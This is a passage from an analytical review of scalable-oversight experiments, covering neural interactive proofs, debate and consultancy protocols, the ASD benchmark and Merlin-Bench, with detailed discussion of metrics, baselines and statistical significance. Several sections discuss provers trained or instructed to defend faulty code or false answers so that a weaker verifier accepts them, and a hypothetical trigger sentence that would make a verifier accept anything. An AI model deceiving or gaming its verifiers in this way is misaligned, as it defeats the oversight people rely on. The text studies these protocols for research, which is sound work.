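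The second main measure was the always-wrong share, the percentage of test programs on which the verifier erred in all ten sampled rollouts. Hammond and Adam-Day use it to approximate the worst-case loss. Most protocols did significantly better than the solo verifier, and mnip did best. But a low share alone does not show skill, because a verifier guessing at random would almost never be wrong ten times in a row.

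mnip's success may not have come from cross-examination. In the mnip transcript from after training, the program checks whether a continued fraction equals a given ordinary fraction. The verifier asked one prover to explain the main loop and the other whether the order of operations could cause errors. It then asked the first prover about very large numbers and the second about the accuracy of the comparison. In each round it sent both questions before reading either reply, but it never asked both provers about the same detail. They therefore had little opportunity to contradict each other, and the second prover served, at least in this exchange, as a second opinion. Both described the program as correct, and the verifier accepted it.

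Hammond and Adam-Day also measured how much nip helped before any training. The verifier was more accurate with the prover than alone at all three levels of difficulty, and accuracy fell as the problems got harder. Part of the benefit therefore comes from the instructions and the exchange, without any training. It can also come from the verifier having more text to work with.

### How the ranking changes

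Stabilised training greatly reduced the drift towards rejection, and it changed how the protocols compared.

| Measure | Ordinary expert iteration | Stabilised expert iteration |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the solo verifier | lower than under every protocol | much higher than under ordinary training |
| Accuracy under the protocols | nip and mnip gain most over the solo verifier | small changes, some up and some down; debate improves |
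| Always-wrong share | most protocols well below the solo verifier; mnip lowest | lower for every protocol; debate does particularly well |
| Spread of the solo verifier's accuracy over programs | collapses to always right or always wrong | same collapse |
| Spread under the protocols | little change | little change, except that debate's becomes less extreme |

The solo verifier's accuracy rose sharply while the protocols' changed little, so the gap between them must have narrowed. Some of the advantage that nip and mnip had under ordinary training therefore arose because that scheme had trained the baseline badly. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest that the solo verifier improved because the new scheme is closer to standard supervised fine-tuning. For a verifier without a prover, each replaced verdict is a labelled example consisting of a problem, a program and the right answer. Despite its higher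 average accuracy, the solo verifier still tended to be either always right or always wrong about a given program, so running it repeatedly would help little.

The improvement may also come partly from how the bugs were made. A network trained on thousands of labelled programs could well learn how GPT-4o-mini alters code. If that is part of the explanation, the solo verifier's gain from training would shrink on naturally occurring bugs, while a verifier that relied more on a prover's explanations might lose less. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two possibilities.

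Debate's improvement suggests that its earlier weakness came largely from the training. The verifier received the accuser's objections and the defender's replies under both schemes, but under ordinary expert iteration it learned to reject regardless of their content. Before stabilised training, debate's verifier also tended to be either always right or always wrong on a given program. Afterwards, its accuracies were more spread out, and it was always wrong on far fewer programs.

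With the stabilised scheme, the share of programs that the verifier always misjudges is lower under every protocol, which fits how the scheme changes the training data. Ordinary expert iteration leaves out the programs that the verifier keeps misjudging, whereas the stabilised scheme puts some of them back with the correct answer. This helps the verifier with similar test programs if it can learn to recognise them.

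This makes the first set of results hard to use alone when choosing a protocol. Under ordinary training, nip and mnip look clearly better than debate. Changing how the verifier learns, without changing any protocol's rules, makes debate one of the better choices for avoiding consistent errors. A fair comparison would give each protocol, and the solo verifier, the training scheme that suits it best.

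### Limitations and the cost of training a persuasive prover

Hammond and Adam-Day name three limitations that apply to this experiment. They didn't train the language models with reinforcement learning, which would have been closer to the theory. Their two tasks are far from representative of what AI systems now do. They also left out variants of the protocols, such as debates in which both provers send their messages at the same time, and open protocols in which a prover chooses which verdict to argue for. An open version of nip would be especially informative, because the prover's choice of side would give the verifier the prover's own verdict on whether the program works.

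In slides for an April 2025 conference talk, Hammond and Adam-Day concluded that their new protocols perform well, and more robustly than the existing ones, but that the training algorithms still need a lot of work. They have continued to change the training method. Their page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists provers based on the open model Qwen2.5-32B that they trained for debate with direct preference optimisation instead of expert iteration, but it gives no results for them.

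Training in these games depends on teaching a powerful prover to mislead a weaker verifier at least some of the time. In the paper's ethics statement, Hammond and Adam-Day warn that making AI systems as persuasive as possible, even if only to other AI systems, could lead to people being manipulated.

In the code experiment, this follows from the way expert iteration selects its data. Suppose the verifier sees equal numbers of correct and faulty programs, and accepts 80 percent of the correct ones and 40 percent of the faulty ones. One third of the rollouts the nip prover then learns from are successful defences of faulty code. The prover may have missed the bug in some of them, but the training rewards the defence either way. The instructions present the deception as part of a test, which might keep the prover from behaving the same way elsewhere, but the experiment doesn't measure this.

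Training only helpful provers would avoid this, but the verifier would be as defenceless against deception as the one Anil and colleagues trained that way. A developer could instead discard the persuasive prover after training and keep only the verifier. The verifier would then have to question a model it had never trained with, and its accuracy with the old prover might not predict its accuracy with the new one.

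## Metrics, baselines and benchmarks for comparing protocols

In the code experiment, the ranking of the protocols changed when Hammond and Adam-Day changed how the verifier learned. A ranking also depends on which errors the experimenter counts, which baseline the protocols are compared with, and which programs are in the test set.

### Accuracy, precision and recall

Accuracy, the share of right verdicts, doesn't show how the errors are spread across programs. If a verifier is right in 65 percent of its runs on every program, a majority vote over many runs would make it almost perfect. The vote wouldn't help a verifier with the same accuracy that is always right on 65 percent of the programs and always wrong on the rest.

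Precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct, depends on the proportion of faulty programs in the test set. A verifier that accepts 80 percent of correct programs and 40 percent of faulty ones has a precision of 67 percent when half the programs are faulty, 95 percent when a tenth are, and 18 percent when nine tenths are. A precision measured on a balanced test set therefore doesn't apply to a setting where bugs are rarer or more common.

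Recall, the share of correct programs that the verifier accepts, contains no information about faulty ones. Hammond and Adam-Day support their two questioning protocols by citing a low false negative rate and a high true positive rate. These are the same fact stated twice, because the two rates always add up to 1. On a balanced test set, a reader can still recover the share of faulty programs accepted from recall and precision:

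$$\text{share of faulty programs accepted} = \text{recall} \times \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}.$$

With a precision of 80 percent and a recall of 60 percent, for example, the verifier accepts 15 percent of the faulty programs.

### Ten failures in ten runs

The always-wrong share is meant to show consistent errors that accuracy does not reveal. If the verifier errs on a program with probability $e$ in each of ten independent runs, it errs in all ten with probability $e^{10}$.

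| Error rate on one program | Chance of ten errors in ten rollouts |
|---|---|
| 10% | one in ten billion |
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Majority voting won't help with a program that the verifier misjudges 80 percent of the time, but such a program has only an 11 percent chance of being counted in the always-wrong share. The measure mainly captures programs with error rates above about 93 percent, where the chance of ten failures out of ten is more than half.

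Counting the programs that a verifier gets wrong in every run can rank two verifiers differently than a majority vote would. Suppose verifier A errs 80 percent of the time on 40 percent of the programs, and 5 percent of the time on the rest. Verifier B always errs on 10 percent of the programs, and errs about 28 percent of the time on the rest. Both have an accuracy of 65 percent. Over ten runs, A would be wrong every time on about 4 percent of the programs and B on 10 percent, so A looks better. But a majority vote over many runs would leave A wrong on 40 percent of the programs and B on only 10 percent.

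Randomness alone also lowers the always-wrong share. If verifier B replaced its verdict with a coin toss in one run out of ten, its error rate on the hopeless programs would fall from 100 to 95 percent. Its always-wrong share would drop from 10 to 6 percent, even though it would be slightly less accurate. Conversations may have a similar effect, because the agents sample every message at random and the verifier sees a different exchange in each run. That variation could account for part of the protocols' advantage over the solo verifier on this measure.

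A more useful metric would be the number of programs on which the verifier errs in at least six of ten rollouts. A program on which the verifier errs 80 percent of the time has a 97 percent chance of being counted, and one on which it errs 10 percent of the time is almost never counted. This requires no new rollouts, because Hammond and Adam-Day already plot how often the verifier was right on each program.

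### Provers the verifier has not met

None of these measures shows how the verifier would fare against a different prover. Suppose a verifier gives the right verdict in every test run, but would accept any program if the prover's message contained a certain sentence, which the test prover never writes. Its accuracy, precision and recall are 100 percent and its always-wrong share is zero, but its soundness error is 1, because a prover that found the sentence could get every faulty program accepted.

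If a verifier accepts none of about 490 faulty programs, with one run on each, we can be 95 percent confident that it accepts less than 0.6 percent of such programs on average. This conclusion applies only to programs from the same source, defended by the same prover.

Experimenters can widen the test by instructing the prover to lie. Zhang and colleagues ran two such stress tests, in which one language model defended wrong answers and another, acting as verifier, rejected most of the defences. A prover that kept trying could learn from the defences the verifier accepted, so even a high rejection rate in these tests is only weak evidence of soundness. *Trust but Verify* states that its protocol assumes a prover that defends its real best answer, and that a strategic prover could defeat the protocol's confidence signal.

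### How large a gap has to be

The code experiment's test set has about 975 programs. For a verifier with an accuracy of 65 percent and one verdict per program, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{975}} \approx 0.015,$$

or 1.5 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 3 points either side of the measured accuracy.

The difference in accuracy between two protocols is less certain than either accuracy alone. With separate test sets of this size, it must exceed about 4.2 points to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. Testing both protocols on the same programs lowers this threshold, because programs that are easy for everyone no longer affect the comparison. If the two verifiers disagree on 20 percent of the programs, a difference of about 2.8 points is enough.

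Small differences in score are therefore weak evidence for ranking protocols. If five equally good protocols were each tested on a different set of 975 programs, the highest score would exceed the lowest by about 3.6 points on average. A gap of a point or two between single-prover questioning and two-prover cross-examination would be no reason to prefer either. A gain of 11 points over the solo verifier, however, is much too large to come from the choice of programs alone.

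Hammond and Adam-Day's error bars measure the variation between training runs with different random seeds, not the error from the choice of test programs. If all the runs share one test set, as is usual, an unlucky choice of programs shifts every run's results in the same direction and leaves the error bars unchanged. More rollouts per program don't remove this error either, because they average out the randomness of individual verdicts but still use the same programs.

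How the data is split can distort the results more than the size of the dataset. Hammond and Adam-Day don't state whether they kept each problem's correct and faulty programs together in either the training set or the test set. If they split the programs individually at random, about 90 percent of the test programs would have their partner in the training set. A verifier that remembered the partner's label could then answer correctly by giving the opposite label, without checking any code. This would inflate the accuracy of both the solo verifier and the protocols, and could shrink the differences between them.

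### What to compare a protocol with

The solo verifier is the natural first baseline, but measuring how much a protocol could have gained also requires the prover's accuracy when it works alone. A protocol that raised accuracy from the solo verifier's 60 percent to 62 would have achieved nearly all of the possible gain if GPT-4o alone scored 62, but only a small part of it if GPT-4o scored 90. Hammond and Adam-Day's comparisons don't include the prover's solo accuracy on the code task.

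Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared debate with two baselines on questions about a written article. The judge answered without the article in the lower baseline and could read all of it in the upper one. Debate beat the lower baseline but not the upper one. A judge can beat the lower baseline without weighing arguments well, because the debaters quote from the article.

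Hammond and Adam-Day's formal definition of the game requires that the verifier can't do well when the provers send random messages, and the random prover they used in the graph task tests this assumption. A verifier that does well against a random prover didn't need help, so the task is too easy to test the protocol. Random text would be a poor baseline for language models, because a verifier would quickly learn to ignore it. A better baseline would be answers taken from a conversation about another program, which would match the real ones in length and style but contain nothing relevant.

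Untrained agents provide a third comparison, which is most useful when the experimenter also trains the solo verifier. Suppose training raises the solo verifier's accuracy from 55 to 65 percent and the questioning protocol's from 62 to 70. The prover adds 7 points before training and 5 afterwards. Comparing the trained protocol with the untrained solo verifier would show a gain of 15 points, but the solo verifier could have gained 10 of those points through training without a prover.

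### The extra text in a conversation

A verifier that asks questions reads and writes more text than one that gives its verdict at once. At the limit of 150 words per message, five questions and five answers add 1,500 words, about five times the length of an average problem description in the code task. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token (a word or part of a word), so a longer exchange lets it do more computation before the verdict. This extra computation may improve its verdicts even if the prover knows nothing useful, a problem called the compute confound.

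Three controls would separate these effects:

- The verifier questions itself. GPT-4o-mini plays both roles under the same rules, with the same training and message limits. Any remaining advantage of the real protocol comes from the stronger model.
- The solo verifier writes out its own reasoning, using as many tokens as the conversation contained. This shows whether a dialogue is a better use of the text than a monologue.
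- The solo verifier gives several independent verdicts and takes a majority vote, at the same total cost as the conversation.

The theory centers on a bounded verifier, so a scientific comparison should hold the verifier's computation fixed. The prover's cost should be considered separately, because anyone paying for the system also pays for the answers of the prover, which is the larger model.

The random prover in the graph task partly serves as such a control. Hammond and Adam-Day report no equivalent for the code task, where they compare the verifier's performance with and without conversation. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain on that task came from GPT-4o's knowledge.

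Kenton and colleagues found that letting the judge reason in writing had little effect on its accuracy. This suggests that extra text alone did not help much on their tasks, although they did not match the amount of text. They also cite a 2023 result by Huang and others that debate between copies of a model is no better at reasoning tasks than a majority vote over the same number of responses. That comparison is about a model improving its own answers, so it doesn't settle whether debate helps a weaker judge.

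Another control for debate is double consultancy, in which the judge reads a separate case for each answer but the advocates don't respond to each other. The judge still hears both sides and reads a similar amount of text, so any further gain from debate must come from the rebuttals. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study that trained models to debate found double consultancy to be its strongest baseline.

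*Trust but Verify* comes closest to the self-questioning control. Its experiment uses GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions. The system reports an answer as reliable if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it during the exchange. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the prover in every row of the table, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 is the separate verifier.

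| Method | Calls per question | Accuracy on all questions | Share reported as reliable | Accuracy on that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call in which Sonnet plays both roles | 1 | 78.8% | 63% | 83.9% |
| Separate verifier | about 3 | 76.8% | 77% | 84.2% |
| Separate verifier that must challenge at least once | about 6 | 79.8% | 65% | 89.9% |
| Eight samples, reliable if all agree | 8 | 83.3% | 72% | 91.5% |
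| Debate among three copies, two rounds | 9 | 83.3% | 95% | 85.7% |

A separate verifier did not make the answers more accurate overall. With about three calls instead of one, the system could report more answers at nearly the same accuracy. Eight independent samples did better than the stricter verifier in every column except the number of calls. However, the 1.6-point difference in the last column could easily be due to chance, given subsets of about 130 to 140 questions.

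The one-call version both removes the separation between the roles and replaces Haiku with Sonnet as the verifier. A cleaner control would use Sonnet for both roles in separate calls. Equal numbers of calls wouldn't mean equal computation, because a single call can contain a whole imagined dialogue.

Zhang and colleagues make a theoretical comparison of two ways a person could check a matrix product with the same effort, either multiplying the matrices out or doing five small random checks. Only the random checks meet the paper's targets for both kinds of error. This result depends on how demanding each check is for a person, which the paper assumes rather than measures.

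### Scoring the agent instead of the judge

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think the judge's accuracy is the wrong measure for oversight. High accuracy can come from what they call OpenTrust, where the judge believes whichever answer the agent chooses.

They propose to measure the agent's incentive instead. In the first of two runs on the same question, the agent argues for the true answer, and the judge ends up giving that answer probability $p_T$. In the second, the agent argues for the false answer, and the judge gives the false answer probability $p_F$. The agent score difference (ASD) is

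$$\text{ASD} = \ln p_T - \ln p_F.$$

If the judge believes the truthful agent with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29. The two probabilities need not sum to 1 because they come from separate conversations. Under OpenTrust both are 1, so the ASD is 0 and the agent gains nothing by being truthful.

The logarithm becomes infinite if the judge gives an answer no chance at all. For their experiments, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore used the Brier score, which is based on squared distances:

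$$\text{ASD} = -\left[(1-p_T)^2 + p_F^2\right] + \left[p_T^2 + (1-p_F)^2\right].$$

The squares cancel, leaving $2(p_T - p_F)$, which is 0.4 in the example. The two versions can rank protocols differently. If the judge believes the truthful agent with probability 0.05 and the liar with probability 0.01, the logarithmic ASD rises to 1.6, but the Brier version falls to 0.08.

The simplified formula also shows that the new measure is closer to the old one than the argument implies. If a coin toss decides whether the agent argues for the true answer, the judge's average probability for the true answer is $\frac{1}{2}(p_T + 1 - p_F)$, which equals $\frac{1}{2} + \text{ASD}/4$. Ranking protocols by the Brier ASD is therefore the same as ranking them by this average. The new measure adds a safeguard against crediting protocols, such as OpenTrust, for the agent's honesty.

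It adds nothing new in the single-prover code task, where the prover always argues for acceptance and half the programs are correct. Here $p_T$ and $p_F$ correspond to the acceptance rates for correct and faulty programs, and their difference is 1 minus the sum of the average completeness and soundness errors. Accuracy on a balanced test set gives the same information.

The benchmark's first test used 100 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K collection, for which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote plausible wrong answers. GPT-4o-mini judged five agents: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. In "propaganda", the judge reads one argument for one answer and can't ask questions. Debate and consultancy each had four versions, with two or four turns and different speaking orders. The last column below is calculated from the formula above.

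| Protocol | ASD (Brier version) | Average probability for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 84 to 86% |
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 81% |
| Propaganda | 1.23 | 81% |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 57 to 59% |

Debate's lead over the judge alone is only 3 to 5 percentage points. If the judge's probability varies by about 30 points from question to question, the standard error for 100 questions is 3 points, so the lead could be due to chance. It could also come from the extra text, because the debaters wrote out their reasoning while the judge alone had to name an option without writing out any.

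Consultancy's poor result deserves more attention because, of the protocols compared, it most resembles single-prover questioning. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues blame the judge's questions, which they think give the consultant more opportunity to manipulate it. But the prompts also differed. The propaganda agents received the debaters' prompt, which told them to argue as well as they could against an opponent, while the consultants were told that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct. Running propaganda and consultancy with the same prompt would show whether the questions were to blame. The judge also had no training in asking questions, which the neural protocols are supposed to provide.

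One objection to the ASD is that a judge's overconfidence can raise it. Suppose two judges, working alone, both favour the right answer on 80 of 100 questions. One gives its favoured answer a probability of 0.8, which matches how often it is right. The other always gives 0.99. The Brier ASD is 0.72 for the first judge and about 1.18 for the second. A defender could reply that the higher figure is correct, because if training rewards the agent in proportion to the judge's confidence, a more confident judge does create a stronger incentive. The benchmark also reports the judge's own expected score, which penalises overconfidence, and the two figures are best read together.

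The ASD also depends on how well the agent argues for falsehoods. If the judge believes a model with probability 0.8 when it tells the truth and 0.3 when it lies, the Brier ASD is 1.0. If a better liar raises the 0.3 to 0.7, the ASD falls to 0.2 under the same protocol. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their results assume current models can imitate deceptive behaviour reasonably well.

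Kenton and colleagues avoid asking the agent to lie by letting it choose the answer it prefers, then report the judge's accuracy separately for right and wrong choices. With a single consultant, the judge was as convinced by wrong choices as by right ones. With debate, the judge resisted wrong choices much better but did slightly worse when the choice was right. The wrong choices are the agent's own mistakes, which it may defend more naturally than an assigned lie, so the measure doesn't show how the agent would behave if it set out to deceive.

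Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues try to learn about future models by relating the ASD to the agents' persuasiveness. They measure persuasiveness by averaging an agent's scores for arguing each side, with more weight on the side where it scores higher. In debate, more persuasive agents had a higher ASD, which they take as a hopeful sign for stronger models. Part of this relationship follows from the definitions. When two identical debaters speak simultaneously, $p_F$ is always $1 - p_T$, so the ASD and the persuasiveness score both depend only on $p_T$. Raising $p_T$ from 0.7 to 0.9 raises the ASD from 0.8 to 1.6 and the persuasiveness score from −0.43 to −0.29. The trend also comes from only five agents, so it is weak evidence about future models.

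Like accuracy, the ASD is an average over questions. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call for a worst-case version, because a protocol that usually rewards honesty could still let a single piece of dangerous code through.

### Shared code for further comparisons

Hammond and Adam-Day have published their code, with links to both datasets and the programs that generated them. Other researchers can define a new protocol by specifying its channels and turn order, then test it with the same data, models and training method as the existing ones. The self-questioning control shouldn't require a new protocol, only GPT-4o-mini as the prover. Repeating the original code experiment exactly is harder, because it depends on OpenAI continuing to offer fine-tuning for the same two models.

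SOlib, the Python package behind the ASD benchmark, lets a researcher write a protocol as a short program and run it with any agent and judge on a set of questions with known answers. It only evaluates models, whereas Hammond and Adam-Day's code also trains them.

Training several prover-verifier pairs from different random seeds lets an experimenter test verifiers on unfamiliar provers with little extra compute. With ten trained pairs, an experimenter could run every verifier against every prover, giving ten original pairings and 90 new ones. If accuracy dropped sharply in the new pairings, the verifiers had learned the habits of their own provers rather than how to check a program. Good results in all 100 pairings would still not show how the verifiers handle kinds of deception that none of the ten provers had learned.

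## What newer and larger language models do in these protocols

The code experiment trained a small model from 2024 as a verifier to find planted bugs. Three works from 2026 use much newer models in similar exchanges, but each sets in advance something that Hammond and Adam-Day's agents had to learn. *Trust but Verify* pairs two off-the-shelf models and uses the verifier's verdict to decide which answers to withhold. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* uses language-model agents as provers and exact programs as verifiers. Zhang and colleagues use a person as the verifier and calculate what that person's checks can guarantee.

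### Untrained models that withhold doubtful answers

One attempt in *Trust but Verify* goes as follows.

1. The prover picks an answer to a multiple-choice question and supports it with three to five sub-claims and a short argument.
2. The verifier accepts, rejects, or challenges the sub-claim it finds weakest.
3. After a challenge, the prover defends that sub-claim and may change its answer. The attempt then returns to step 2, for up to 12 verifier turns.

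The system reports an answer if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it. It withholds the rest, which could then go to a stronger model or a person. The table gives results for the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond.

| Prover | Verifier | Right, all questions | Share reported | Right, reported | Right, withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 (main text) | 76.8% | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
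| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 (appendix) | 74.2% | 55% | 93.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 77.8% | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.4% | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5-pro, up to six attempts | 92.9% | 75% | 97.3% | 80.0% |

The first two rows seem to describe the same set-up, but the share of answers reported differs by 22 points, or about five standard errors. Something in the prompts or settings probably changed between the runs, and the paper doesn't explain what. The main baseline, which reports an answer only when eight samples all agree, reported 72 percent of answers, and 91.5 percent of those were right. The first run reported slightly more answers than this baseline but made more mistakes, while the second made fewer mistakes but reported far fewer answers.

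Reflexion, a baseline that uses less compute, did worse. In Reflexion, a model repeatedly criticises and revises its own answer, and the system reports only the answers that never change. Sonnet kept its answer on 93 percent of questions and was right on 82.6 percent of those, hardly better than on the rest. The eight-sample baselines for GPT-5.4 and Gemini used extended thinking, so they aren't comparable with the rows above.

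The dialogue and the eight samples catch partly different mistakes. With a stricter verifier that challenges by default, both methods reported an answer to 107 of the questions, and 96.3 percent of those answers were right. All eight samples agreed on a wrong answer 12 times, and the verifier withheld 8 of those answers. Using both methods takes about 14 calls per question, so a fair comparison would use 14 samples.

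Zhang and colleagues, including all three researchers behind *Trust but Verify*, later sorted the same kind of runs by whether the prover's first answer was right. This gives average versions of the two errors in the definition of a proof system. The second set of questions consists of 513 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE).

| Questions | Prover and verifier | Right first answers accepted | Wrong first answers accepted | Sum of the two average errors |
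|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 101 of 151 | 7 of 47 | 0.48 |
| GPQA | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 83 of 153 | 2 of 45 | 0.50 |
| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 109 of 190 | 3 of 8 | 0.80 |
| HLE | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 24 of 96 | 134 of 417 | 1.07 |
| HLE | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 158 of 215 | 110 of 298 | 0.63 |

On GPQA, most errors are failures of completeness. GPT-5.4-mini accepted only two wrong answers but withheld nearly half of the right ones. In chemistry it accepted 15 of 93 answers, all of them right, and withheld 42 other right answers, about three quarters of the total. *Trust but Verify* attributes such results to the verifier's ability to notice a broken step in a derivation without knowing the subject. The chemistry verdicts were better than chance, since 15 answers picked at random would all have been right less than once in a thousand tries.

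On HLE, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. Its rates of accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones therefore sum to more than 1, which means that the pair fails the validity condition even on average. The difference is small enough to be chance, so Haiku's verdicts may have carried no information. *Trust but Verify* suggests that Haiku challenged what it partly understood and accepted what it couldn't evaluate.

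This collapse shows up only when someone compares the accuracy of reported and withheld answers, which requires knowing which answers are right. The paper says the collapse is a sign, available without known answers, that the task is beyond the verifier's ability, but that can't be right as it stands. A user with unlabelled questions would see Haiku accept 31 percent of the answers and have no reason to suspect that these were no more accurate than the others.

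### Provers that know the method and still fail

When a dialogue between two models ends in a wrong verdict, either model may be at fault. Yankai Shu and colleagues avoid this ambiguity in Merlin-Bench, a benchmark introduced in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*. Its 100 test cases come from 15 problem families, and all the claims are true. In the interactive families, the verifier would accept a false claim with probability below one in eight million, and it almost never rejects a prover that follows the protocol. A failed run is therefore the prover's failure, and the score measures how closely a real prover matches the honest prover in the theory.

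The prover is a language model agent that can write and run code. It has ten minutes and a single attempt. In 36 cases it sends one certificate, such as a largest possible flow through a network and a cut that proves no larger flow exists. In 40 cases it has to complete an interactive proof. The other 24 cases use existing formal tools: Lean for mathematics, Dafny for programs, and DRAT for proofs that a formula has no solution. Shu and colleagues tested ten models, six of which are shown in the table.

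| Model | One certificate (36) | Interactive proof (40) | Formal tools (24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, mean of three runs | 25.0 | 21.0 | 16.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, mean of three runs | 19.7 | 9.3 | 12.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 | 18 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21 | 13 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 | 3 | 3 |

In the sum-check protocol, one of the interactive families, the prover claims a value for the sum of a polynomial over all ways of setting its variables to 0 or 1. For example, $g(x_1,x_2) = x_1 + 2x_1x_2$ has the values 0, 0, 1 and 3 at the four settings, so the prover claims that the sum is 4.

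1. The prover adds up $g$ over both values of $x_2$ and sends the result, $4x_1$. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 4.
2. The verifier picks a random number for $x_1$, say 5. The polynomial $4x_1$ now equals 20, which becomes the new claim.
3. The prover sends $g(5,x_2) = 5 + 10x_2$. The verifier checks that $5 + 15 = 20$.
4. The verifier picks a random number for $x_2$, say 3, and checks that $5 + 10 \times 3$ equals $g(5,3)$, which it computes itself.

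A prover that claimed a wrong sum would have to send a wrong polynomial at some point, and a wrong polynomial agrees with the right one at only a few numbers. An honest prover can pass this check, but its message in step 3 depends on the 5 it received in step 2. If it fails to use that number, repeats a message or uses the wrong format, the verifier rejects a true claim. Merlin-Bench's version has up to 400 rounds.

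Shu and colleagues examined one run of each GPT model on the 40 interactive cases. Sol had the right method in 32 cases and passed 24. Terra had it in 16 and passed 9. When a run had the right method but still failed, the cause was a fault such as a bug in the agent's code or an unfinished exchange. Across all 40 cases, practical errors such as malformed messages and lost state occurred in 7 of Sol's runs and 18 of Terra's, including some runs where the method was also wrong.

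An experiment with extra instructions for Terra separates knowing the method from carrying it out. General hints about the method raised the number of cases with a sound approach from 16 to 22, but Terra still passed only 9. Practical, non-mathematical advice, such as recording the verifier's messages and leaving time for the final submission, raised the number of passes to 14. A strategy for the specific case raised passes to 22.

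These results suggest that the completeness error of an interactive protocol is larger than the theory implies. If each message had an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, an honest prover would get through 400 rounds only 2 percent of the time. An agent can avoid this compounding of errors by writing a program that produces every message, because the program's messages tend to be either all right or all wrong. A prover that answers questions about code in English writes each answer separately, so with a 5 percent chance of a bad answer to each question, it would give at least one bad answer in 23 percent of five-question exchanges. A learned verifier can tolerate a weak answer where an exact one can't, but it then also has to decide which weak answers to tolerate.

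It is unclear how much of the drop from 25 of 36 to 21 of 40 comes from the extra rounds, because the problems also differ. The certificate cases come from NP, while the interactive ones include PSPACE-hard problems such as evaluating logical formulas with alternating "for all" and "there exists". A cleaner test would keep the problem the same and change the number of rounds. For example, the prover in the sum-check protocol could handle two variables at a time, which would halve the number of rounds but lengthen each message from 6 coefficients to 36 when the degree in each variable is 5.

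The gap between the two GPT models also calls for some caution, because the selection of cases favours Sol. Shu and colleagues kept only cases that Sol could complete when given the reference solution and that at least one weaker model failed without help. Results also depend on the agent framework. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 12 interactive cases with one framework and 7 with another.

### Error bounds for a human verifier

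Merlin-Bench's verifiers never make a slip, but a person would. Zhang and colleagues describe each check by two numbers. The false-pass bound $q$ is the largest probability that the check, carried out correctly, passes a false claim. The execution bound $c$ is the smallest probability that the person carries it out correctly. A false claim fails the check whenever the person makes no mistake and the check exposes the fault, so it passes with probability at most

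$$\bar q = 1 - c\,(1-q).$$

The person rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it after $n$ passes, so they accept a false claim with probability at most $\bar q^{\,n}$. They accept a true claim with probability at least $(ac)^n$, where $a$ is the smallest probability that an honest model gives a usable answer. Zhang and colleagues don't assume that rounds are independent, but they require the bounds on each round to hold whatever happened in earlier rounds.

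Zhang and colleagues' worked example is a claim that a 20-by-20 matrix $C$ is the product of $A$ and $B$. The person picks a random column of zeros and ones, multiplies it by $B$ and then by $A$, and compares the result with $C$ times the same column. If $C$ is wrong, the comparison exposes the error at least half the time, so $q$ is 1/2. They set $a$ at 0.99 and assume that a fixed amount of effort is divided equally among the checks. The table follows from their formulas.

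| Checks | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.5% | 92.9% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 91.1% |
| 6 | 1.7% | 86.6% |

If false claims may pass at most 5 percent of the time and true claims must pass at least 90 percent of the time, exactly five checks are needed. With four, false claims pass too often. With six, true claims fail too often because each check gets less effort and there is one more check to pass.

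The result is much worse for the conference schedule. Suppose the schedule must meet 100 requirements and the organizer does each check correctly 90 percent of the time. If there is one conflict, a random check catches it with probability 0.009, so the organizer needs 332 passed checks to bring the risk below 5 percent. If only one question in five is a random check and the rest follow up on the conversation, the organizer needs 1,663 questions. A true claim would almost never survive that many rounds, because one mistaken check is enough to reject it. Checking all 100 requirements once would take far less work.

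Local checks are therefore useful when each one has a good chance of exposing a false claim. In the matrix example, any wrong entry affects half of the random columns. Local checks are less useful for finding most program bugs, which affect only one place, like the conflict in the schedule.

No people took part in the paper's experiments, so $c$ and $a$ are assumptions. Zhang and colleagues warn that an average success rate wouldn't justify them, because a hostile model could give accurate answers in a form that is harder to check. They propose a study with three conditions: one check of the whole claim, small checks on evidence laid out in advance, and small checks on evidence that the model supplies on request. Comparing the last two would show whether the conversation itself helps.

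### When the verifier no longer needs help

Hammond and Adam-Day's setting assumes a verifier that can't solve the task alone. GPT-4o-mini met this assumption on their planted bugs, but a current small model may not. If it judged 95 percent of the programs correctly by itself, no protocol could improve its accuracy by more than 5 percentage points, and a test set of 975 programs would be too small to distinguish five protocols within that range.

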